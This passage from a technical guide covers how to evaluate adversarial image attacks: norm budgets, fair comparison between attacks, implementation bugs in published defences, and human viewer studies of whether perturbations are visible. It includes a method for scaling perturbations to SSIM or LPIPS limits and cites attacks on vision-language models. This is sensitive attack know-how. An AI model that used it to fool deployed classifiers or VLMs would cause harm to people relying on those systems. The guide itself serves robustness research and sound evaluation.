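| 10 on a few images, much less on the rest | one norm computed for a whole batch |

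*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) builds part of this check into a benchmark for attacks. Its code ignores an attack's reported norm and computes the distance between the original image and the one the attack returns. An attack succeeds at a budget of ε only if the model misclassifies the returned image and this distance is at most ε.

An attack can stay within its budget and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues recommend confirming that the success rate rises with the budget and that an attack with no limit reaches 100%. They also point out that no model can beat random guessing at an L_∞ budget of 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image solid grey. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) applied these tests to SABRE, a published defence whose paper reported about 93% accuracy at that budget. Accuracy appeared that high because a bug hid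 the useful gradients from the attack. After he changed one line of code, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of 8/255.

### Comparing attacks fairly

A fair comparison gives every attack the same norm, ε, image resolution, rounding and access to the model. A small mismatch in ε can reverse a ranking. On VGG-16, Poursaeed and colleagues' image-dependent generator beat the iterative universal algorithm by 2 points at an L_∞ budget of 10. The generator's fooling rate was 14 points lower at a budget of 7, so a unit error that cut only its budget to 7 would have made it look clearly worse than the universal algorithm. Conversely, *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more.

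Attacks given the same budget may use different amounts of it. Shirian and colleagues handled this by matching the realised norms when they studied whether L_1 attacks still work with a cap on how much any entry may change. For each image that the capped attack fooled, they measured the L_1 norm it had used, then ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that norm as its budget. The capped perturbations still had smaller peaks and spread over more entries, so lower budget use alone did not explain the difference.

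A common limit has to apply while each attack is running. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* describes the alternative of letting every attack finish and then clipping its images to the same ball. Shirian and colleagues found that an attack kept within the limit throughout can keep up to 88 percentage points more of its success than one clipped afterwards. Clipping at the end removes part of the perturbation when the attack can no longer use the budget elsewhere, so it penalises any attack designed for a different limit.

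An attacker's access to the model includes how often they may use it. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each implementation by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack found, with 100% the best possible score. Under L_1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 90.9% and ranked near the top. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26% and ranked near the bottom, because it started from five random points instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbation budgets.

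This mismatch is in computation, not in the norm, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on a default setting. A paper should therefore report the library, version and settings for every attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found the same flaw in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. Cinà and colleagues credit that work with showing that some attack code returns the perturbation from its last step, even when an earlier one was better.

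Counting only the passes made at attack time is misleading for a generator, because most of the computation happens in training. A comparison with PGD should state how many images the generator was trained on and whether it had access to the target model's gradients. It should also report attacks on the model used for training separately from attacks on unseen models.

Attacks can also be compared fairly at a matched success rate instead of a fixed ε. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) compares four attacks at an L_∞ budget of 16/255 and again at the budget each needs to succeed on about half the images. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterative fast gradient sign method, needs 22/255, while the newer MDCSMEF needs only 6/255. Matching the success rate is useful when several attacks would score close to 100% at the usual budget, but it still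 compares them at only one point. *BlackboxBench* (2023) notes that an attack that is limited at small budgets may outperform others at large ones. A curve over all thresholds covers both cases.

The older method in a comparison also needs checking against its published results. SABRE's paper reported that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model succeeded more than 70% of the time at a budget of 0.3. According to Carlini, the correct figure is 11%, so the faulty baseline greatly exaggerated the new defence's improvement. Some papers make the opposite error and repeat a defence's original accuracy after a stronger attack has lowered it. Carlini and colleagues advise using the lower figure.

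Finally, a random-noise control separates the effect of a perturbation's pattern from the effect of its size. The noise should match the attack in more than one norm. Noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 has an L_∞ norm of about 10, but on a 224 × 224 colour image its L_2 norm is only about 2,240. An attack that changes every entry by 10 has an L_2 norm of 3,880, so its control should add or subtract 10 at random in every entry. For any other perturbation, the tester can shuffle the entries at random, which preserves every L_p norm. The shuffled version then needs the same range clipping, rounding and measurement as the attack, since clipping may affect different pixels.

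One random draw per image is enough to estimate how often noise of that size causes an error. To test whether an attack has missed perturbations that fool the model, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per image. If any draw fools the model on an image where the attack failed, the attack needs to be improved. In the CaffeNet experiment described earlier, random directions had a fooling rate of only 10%, which shows that most of the universal perturbation's 85% fooling rate came from its pattern.

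## Testing what people can see

A norm gives the size of a perturbation, but not whether anyone would notice it. Papers that call a perturbation "imperceptible" could mean any of three things:

1. A viewer who has the original alongside cannot find the difference.
2. A viewer who sees only the altered image cannot tell that someone has changed it.
3. A viewer can still name the object.

The answers can differ for the same image. A photograph darkened by 10 grey levels looks different beside the original, but on its own it shows no sign of tampering. A photograph of a dog with heavy noise added is obviously altered but still shows a dog.

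Scoring a robustness test requires only the third condition, because the copied label must stay correct. The second condition matters to a moderator who screens uploaded images. The first matters most to someone who knows the original well, such as a person adding protective noise to their own portraits.

### Forced choice and thresholds

If a tester asks viewers whether they can see a change, the answers depend on their caution as well as their eyesight. A forced-choice test removes the effect of caution. The tester shows the original at the top of the screen, with an exact copy and the altered version below it in random order. The viewer must pick the altered one, even when guessing, so someone who sees no difference is right 50% of the time.

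Suppose a viewer really sees the change in a share q of the trials and guesses in the rest. With k options to choose from, the expected share of correct answers is

$$c=q+\frac{1-q}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{c-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

With two options, a score of 75% means that viewers see the change half the time, which is the usual detection threshold. To find this threshold, the tester measures scores at several budgets and estimates where they cross 75%. If viewers score 52%, 58%, 70% and 90% at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, the threshold is about 10 grey levels. Fitting a smooth curve to all four scores gives a steadier estimate than interpolating between the two nearest points.

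Viewers see a perturbation at the threshold in half the trials, so it is far from invisible. Claiming that a perturbation is invisible requires a score close to 50% and enough answers to make that score meaningful. With 20 answers, a viewer needs 15 correct to beat chance convincingly. Someone who sees a third of the changes would get that many only about 30% of the time, so a test this small will usually fail to detect that they see any.

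When viewers see one image at a time and judge whether it has been altered, the test must also measure how often they wrongly flag clean images. On a set with equal numbers of altered and clean images, viewers who flag 80% of the altered ones are right 80% of the time if they also flag 20% of the clean ones, but only 60% of the time if they flag 60% of the clean ones.

### Why equal norms can look different

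L_p norms do not measure several things that affect what people see. For example, shuffling the entries of a perturbation leaves every L_p norm unchanged, but it can turn a broad stain into fine noise.

**Contrast.** The eye responds to relative differences in light. On a typical screen, light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. Adding 8 grey levels to a value of 128 therefore makes the pixel about 14% brighter, while adding 8 to 240 makes it only 7% brighter.

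**Spatial frequency and viewing distance.** People see stripes best at a few cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle, and finer stripes much less well. An image 299 pixels high, viewed from seven times its height, covers about 8.2 degrees, or 37 pixels per degree. At that distance, stripes one pixel wide have 18 cycles per degree and are hard to see, while stripes four pixels wide have 4.6 and are much easier to see. Halving the distance roughly halves both frequencies, so fine noise that was hidden may appear when the viewer leans in or enlarges the image.

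Texture can make a change harder to see, an effect called masking. A change of 8 grey levels stands out in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, but is easy to miss in grass, where neighbours may differ by 40.

On a standard screen, green supplies about 72% of the brightness of white, red 21% and blue 7%, so the same change is much less visible in blue than in green.

**Location and time.** People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) puts this region at about 5 degrees across, with resolution falling steadily outside it. A viewer with more time can look at more of the image.

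The kind of change also matters. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports how often viewers preferred an attacked image to its original. For an iterative gradient attack that adds noise, the share fell from 49.7% to 33.2% when the average L_∞ norm rose to about 88 grey levels. For two attacks that change colours and textures, the share fell by only 3 to 4 points as the changes grew, which was not statistically significant.

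### When the original is available

Sen and colleagues, who surveyed the use of pixel norms, also tested how well those norms match perception. They used 299 × 299 pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with ten kinds of perturbation. Viewers pressed a key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time and submitted the image when it first looked different. They could also step back to the original. Of the 68 people who enrolled online, 42 passed all four attention checks.

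Eight of the perturbations changed every entry in a chosen set by the same amount a, raising values below 128 and lowering the rest. If s entries change, the L_p norm is a · s^(1/p). Two perturbations with the same s therefore have equal norms at the same a, for every p. If any L_p norm matched perception, viewers would notice both at the same a.

A change to 288 red values scattered over the cat photograph became noticeable at a median of 62 grey levels, but a change to 288 red values around the cat's eyes became noticeable at 37. On the panda, viewers noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 57.5, and a change to all three channels of 96 scattered pixels at 31. No choice of p can explain either gap, because all four changes altered 288 values.

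Some norms still fit better than others. The table converts the median results for five perturbations of the panda into four norms. For the fast gradient sign method, the last three figures assume that every entry changes by the same amount.

| Perturbation when just noticeable | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 288 scattered red values | 16,600 | 976 | 380 | 57.5 |
| All channels of 96 scattered pixels | 8,900 | 526 | 205 | 31 |
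| Central square, 101 × 101 pixels | 184,000 | 1,050 | 188 | 6 |
| Whole image | 2,550,000 | 4,920 | 613 | 9.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 1,070,000 | 2,070 | 260 | 4 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 285 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 14 |

If a norm matched perception perfectly, every value in its column would be the same. L_3 comes closest, and Sen and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their full data, but the largest L_3 value is still more than three times the smallest.

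The median viewer noticed the fast gradient perturbation on the panda at about 4 grey levels, half of the common budget of 8/255. On the macaw, viewers noticed a PGD perturbation at a median L_2 norm of 1,049, or about 2 grey levels per entry. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' "quasi-imperceptible" L_2 budget of 2,000 allows 5.2 grey levels per entry on their smaller images. The comparison is rough because the perturbations differ. The conditions also favoured detection, because viewers could switch between the original and the altered image in the same place on the screen. Viewers decided for themselves when a change counted as noticeable, so their caution affected the results.

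Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN by showing people 100 pairs of original and attacked ImageNet-style photographs for two seconds each and asking which image looked more realistic. In 500 choices by 50 online workers, the attacked image won 49.4% of the time. The margin of error is about 4.4 points even if all 500 answers are independent. The L_∞ bound was 0.01, which is only 2.55 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Because the question was about realism, viewers could have seen a difference and still had no preference. The result supports a claim about realism at a very small budget, but is little evidence about budgets of 8 or 16 grey levels.

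*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) presents a way to protect portraits from being used to train image generators, and includes a more recent test of those budgets. For each budget, the researchers made 30 pairs of original and perturbed photographs from 10 people's portraits. Viewers chose from three options and were right 35% of the time at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

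If guesses are spread evenly over the three options, the chance level is 33.3%. The formula above then implies that viewers saw the change in about 3%, 41% and 82% of the trials. The threshold, where they see half the changes, is 9 or 10 grey levels. For this attack, 4/255 looks close to invisible, 8/255 is visible in many cases, and 16/255 is plainly visible. The test used only thirty pairs of face photographs, which is a small basis for a general rule.

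The answer options can greatly change the result. *IAP* (2025), a study of small adversarial patches, showed 20 pairs of images to each of 28 people with a machine-learning background and let them answer that both images looked clean. They correctly picked out its patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a rival attack. Blind guessing would score 50% if viewers had to choose one image from each pair, so these viewers must rarely have felt sure enough to choose. Some of them might have beaten chance if they had been made to guess.

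### When viewers see only the altered image

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 online participants to judge photographs of birds one at a time. Each person saw 50 images, with ten photographs each shown clean and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants mostly missed the smallest perturbations. They flagged more than half of the images at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255.

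Two features of the design make these rates hard to generalize. Participants saw each bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory, which a moderator seeing a new upload cannot do. And four in five images were altered, so someone who answered "perturbed" every time would have caught every attack. The detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without the rate for clean images, which the paper plots in the same chart.

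*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection at a larger budget for M-Attack-V2, the attack on vision-language models that it introduces. Viewers saw 25 clean and 25 attacked images in random order and labelled each one. They flagged 42% of the attacked images at a budget of 16 grey levels and 27.4% at 8. At the smaller budget, they made more mistakes on the clean images, so some of the 27.4% must be false alarms.

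| Viewers' task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits in pairs, three options (share correct) | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Single bird photographs, each in five versions (share flagged) | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Single images, half of them clean (share flagged) | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The last two rows report answers to the same question, and the answers differ greatly at 8/255. The repeated photographs probably explain part of the gap. The attacks also differ. Redgrave and Czajka's images come from attacks on bird classifiers, while M-Attack-V2's come from an attack designed to transfer between vision-language models.

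A second study in the M-Attack-V2 paper isolates the effect of the attack better because it fixes the budget at 16. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. The researchers told them that half the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of the two versions of M-Attack. Perturbations with the same L_∞ budget can therefore differ greatly in how visible they are.

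However, these percentages compare the attacks with each other and are not detection rates. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to pick 20, so the average over the four attacks had to be 50%. The 30% for M-Attack-V2 means that its images looked cleaner than the others. If AnyAttack were removed, the figure for M-Attack-V2 would rise without any change to its images.

The recent studies do not support calling a perturbation of 8/255 imperceptible in general. It can go unnoticed in a quick look at unfamiliar images, but viewers often notice it when they can compare versions. At 16/255, viewers who had the original caught most of the changes, and even those without it flagged a large minority.

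### Naming the object

People can often see a perturbation and still easily name the object. In rare cases, a change too faint to notice can influence which name they choose.

According to Sen and colleagues, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter showed in 2018 that people may put two altered thumbnails from MNIST or CIFAR-10 in different categories even when both are equally far from the original under L_0, L_2 or L_∞. Sen and colleagues object that this is weak evidence about whether people notice changes, because people usually see a change in a normal-sized photograph long before it alters what they call the object. The finding still matters for scoring because it means that equal norms do not preserve labels equally well. The labelling studies described earlier support this, as does an informal observation at 8/255 in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution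 Self-Ensembles* (2025).

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made for neural networks also mislead people. They added a layer to ten networks that blurs the image as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, then attacked all ten at once. Thirty-eight people sat 61 cm from a screen and saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers set the L_∞ norm of the perturbations to 32 grey levels, aiming for changes that were noticeable but too small to alter the class for someone with time to look.

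In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 38 people. As a control, they flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which preserves its norm and general texture but breaks its match with the image. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbations than with the flipped ones.

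Part of this effect may come from perturbations that hide important details. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they still made more errors with the real perturbations (13.5% against 8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, with budgets from 2 to 16 grey levels and no time limit. In each, almost 400 participants saw two versions of one photograph, perturbed in different ways, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might see two versions of an elephant photograph and choose which looked more like a clock.

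Participants could not use the original photograph to choose, because both versions shared it. On average, they chose the version that the networks also favoured more often than the 50% expected if the perturbations had no effect on people. The average bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and it grew with the budget.

This effect is reliable but small. The same perturbations usually control a network's answer, but in people they only slightly bias choices that would otherwise be close to chance. The experiments show that a change that looks like harmless noise can affect people's choices, but not that a perturbation of 2 grey levels makes anyone mistake an elephant for a clock.

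*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts more doubt on agreement between people and networks. In its experiments, agreement was weak, depended on which images and answer options the researchers chose, and fell nearly to chance once they controlled for such factors. Differences in the images may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtle perturbations of photographs and matched controls, while much of the earlier debate concerned obviously altered images. Answer options can affect the results of any naming test, because someone who sees neither a cat nor a dog still has to choose one if those are the only options.

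*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) offers participants a button for every class and one for "Cannot tell". With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the extra button helps to separate guesses from recognition. The test also enlarges every image to 256 × 256 screen pixels without smoothing. Each CIFAR-10 pixel becomes an 8 × 8 block, so noise that would be fine-grained at the original size becomes coarse and easy to see. Any result about CIFAR-10 images should therefore be reported with the displayed size.

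### Can another measure replace the norm?

Two common alternatives are SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. With the usual constants, the score for one window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2}$$

Here μ is the mean of a window, σ² is its variance, and σ_xx' is the covariance between the two windows. C_1 and C_2 are small constants, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. Identical windows score 1. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern.

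Unlike a norm, SSIM accounts for masking. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts 8 grey levels at random, so the noise has a variance of 64. In a perfectly flat window, the second factor drops to 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. In a textured window with a variance of 1,600, it drops only to about 0.98.

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained network and compares the results inside it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Demiguise Attack*, write it as

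$$D(x,x')=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\|\omega_l\odot\left(\hat\theta^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat\theta'^{\,l}_{hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

At each position (h, w) of layer l, the network produces a list of features, θ for the original image and θ' for the altered one, and both lists are normalised. The weights ω_l set how much each feature counts, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. Identical images have a distance of 0.

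Researchers disagree on whether image-quality measures are better than norms. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, recommend replacing norms with these measures. They ran six attacks at five strengths on 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 attacked images. Eighteen people in a controlled room, seated at a distance of seven times the picture height, saw each image beside its original and rated the distortion from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The researchers then compared the average ratings with 15 quality measures and three norms. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the images exactly as the viewers did.

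| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L_2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L_0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L_∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

These figures make a strong case against L_∞ but a weak one against norms in general. By rank correlation, L_2 beats 13 of the 15 quality measures, ties with PSNR and loses only to MAD. The tie is no accident, because for images of one size PSNR depends only on the L_2 norm:

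$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2\,n}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

PSNR and L_2 always give the same ranking, so the gap in linear correlation comes from the shape of the scale and the curve fitted to it. PSNR contains no more information about the image than L_2 does.

Sen and colleagues reject L_p norms, SSIM, and the distance between the original and perturbed images in the last hidden layer of a deep network. The last two differed significantly between perturbations at the point where viewers first noticed a change. For the macaw image, the median network distance was 13.6 for a PGD perturbation and 1.8 for scattered red values, although both perturbations were just noticeable.

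Sen and colleagues' experiment shows that distance measured in the attacked network is a poor guide to what people see, but it doesn't test LPIPS. They measured distance in Inception-v3, the same network that the PGD attack had targeted. The attack is designed to change that network's output, so a large distance there is expected even when people see little change. LPIPS also compares features at every position in several layers, while the last hidden layer contains only a summary of the whole image.

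The two studies also varied different things. Fezza and colleagues used noise from six gradient attacks, at strengths from invisible to very annoying. L_2 can rank such images well because their noise patterns are broadly alike and differ greatly in strength. Sen and colleagues deliberately varied the location, colour and spread of the perturbation, and L_2 failed. L_2 is reasonable for comparing the visibility of similar noise patterns on images of one size, but poor for comparing whole-image noise with a small patch. The ratings also cover a wide range, so a high correlation over all of them does not show that a measure can locate the point where a change first becomes visible.

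Wang and colleagues prefer LPIPS because attacks limited by PSNR or SSIM left visible noise in their examples. They judged this by eye, which is weaker evidence than a viewer test. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, is more careful. It reports LPIPS and SSIM at three budgets but does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible, because a low measured distance does not prove that people see no difference.

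Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, have people judge similarity during the attack, so they don't need to choose a measure. A search algorithm proposes up to 20 altered images at a time, a person picks those closest to the original, and the algorithm generates the next set from these. In their experiments, about ten questions were enough to find a misclassified image, and different people made similar choices, which could differ from a ranking by the L_1 norm. The method is far too slow for thousands of images, but it can help check whether a faster measure agrees with people on a few of them.

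### Scaling an output to a perceptual limit

An attacker who wants to keep SSIM or LPIPS within a limit τ can still multiply the raw output r by one factor s, but has to search for s. A single division is enough only for a norm, which grows in proportion to the perturbation. In *RAID*, the average LPIPS distance is 0.09 at a budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, so the first doubling of the budget multiplies the distance by about 2.7 and the second by about 1.7.

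Bisection finds the factor as follows:

1. Start with a low factor that meets the limit, such as 0, and a high factor that exceeds it.
2. Try the factor halfway between them. Build the finished image, including range clipping and rounding, and measure its distance from the original.
3. If the distance is within τ, the trial factor becomes the new low factor. Otherwise it becomes the new high one.
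4. Repeat about ten times and use the low factor.

Each step halves the interval, so ten steps narrow an interval from 0 to 1 to about 0.001.

The flat window from the SSIM example shows what goes wrong without a search. If the noise of 8 grey levels is scaled by s, then

$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{64s^2}{64s^2+58.5}$$

At s = 1 the distance is 0.52. To reach a limit of 0.1, a proportional rule would set s to 0.19, but the distance there is only 0.04. Bisection tries 0.5 (too high), 0.25 (allowed), 0.375 (too high) and 0.3125 (allowed), and settles at about 0.32. The noise is then about 2.5 grey levels, compared with 1.5 under the proportional rule. Rounding to whole grey levels would shift both values, so the search should measure the finished image.

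Bisection works reliably if the distance rises steadily with s. LPIPS comes from a neural network, so this isn't guaranteed. If the distance dips and rises again, the search will still return a factor within the limit, but possibly not the largest one. Checking a few evenly spaced factors first will reveal most such cases. Capping the high factor at the start adds a norm limit.

Training a generator through this step requires a gradient. Ignoring clipping and rounding, let g be the gradient of the distance with respect to the perturbed image, and let u be the desired change in the perturbation, as before. The condition D(x, x + sr) = τ determines how s must change when r does, which gives the correction

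$$v=s\left(u-\frac{u\cdot r}{g\cdot r}\,g\right)$$

For the L_2 norm, g points in the direction of r, and this becomes the formula for radial rescaling. Wang and colleagues instead add the LPIPS distance to the loss as a penalty. This is simpler and needs no search, but like AdvGAN's penalty, it does not guarantee that the distance stays within any limit.

An attacker who optimises against SSIM or LPIPS will also tend to find changes that are more visible than the score indicates. A limit that viewers accepted for ordinary distortions may therefore be too loose for such an attack. The tester should check the limit by showing people images from the attack itself.

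### A small test for a chosen budget

The following test checks whether people can find a perturbation when they have the original. It needs 24 viewers and 40 photographs, and takes each viewer perhaps ten minutes.

1. Choose photographs like those in the robustness test, including some with smooth areas such as sky or skin. Attack each one at four budgets, for example 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and save the finished images as PNG files.
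2. Divide the photographs into four groups of ten. Each viewer sees one group at each budget, and the groups rotate so that every photograph appears equally often at every budget. No viewer sees the same photograph twice.
3. Show the labelled original above an exact copy and the altered version, with their positions chosen at random. Ask which of the lower two images differs from the original, and require an answer.
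4. Fix the size of the images on the screen, turn off zooming, and ask viewers to sit at a stated distance. Either set a time limit or record how long they take.
5. Add four trials with an obvious perturbation and decide in advance how many a viewer may miss before being excluded, as Sen and colleagues did with their attention checks.

This gives 240 answers at each budget. The tester should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. One reasonable rule is that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers must lie below 60%, which means viewers see fewer than a fifth of the changes. With 240 independent answers, this allows at most 128 correct. A perturbation that nobody can see will pass about 86% of the time. Answers from one viewer are not fully independent, so it is safer to compute the interval from the 24 viewers' separate scores.

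A few bad images may barely raise the average. If viewers always find the change in 4 of the 40 photographs and guess on the other 36, the expected score is only 55%. The tester should also list the results for each photograph. Each photograph gets six answers per budget, and guessing will get all six right for about one photograph in 64, so the tester should show any suspicious ones to a new group of viewers.

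For the second question, a different group should see single images, half of them clean, with no photograph repeated. The report should give the share flagged separately for altered and clean images. For the third, another group should name the object by choosing from the full list of classes or pressing a "cannot tell" button. Some of this group should see the clean versions, because people also misname unaltered photographs.
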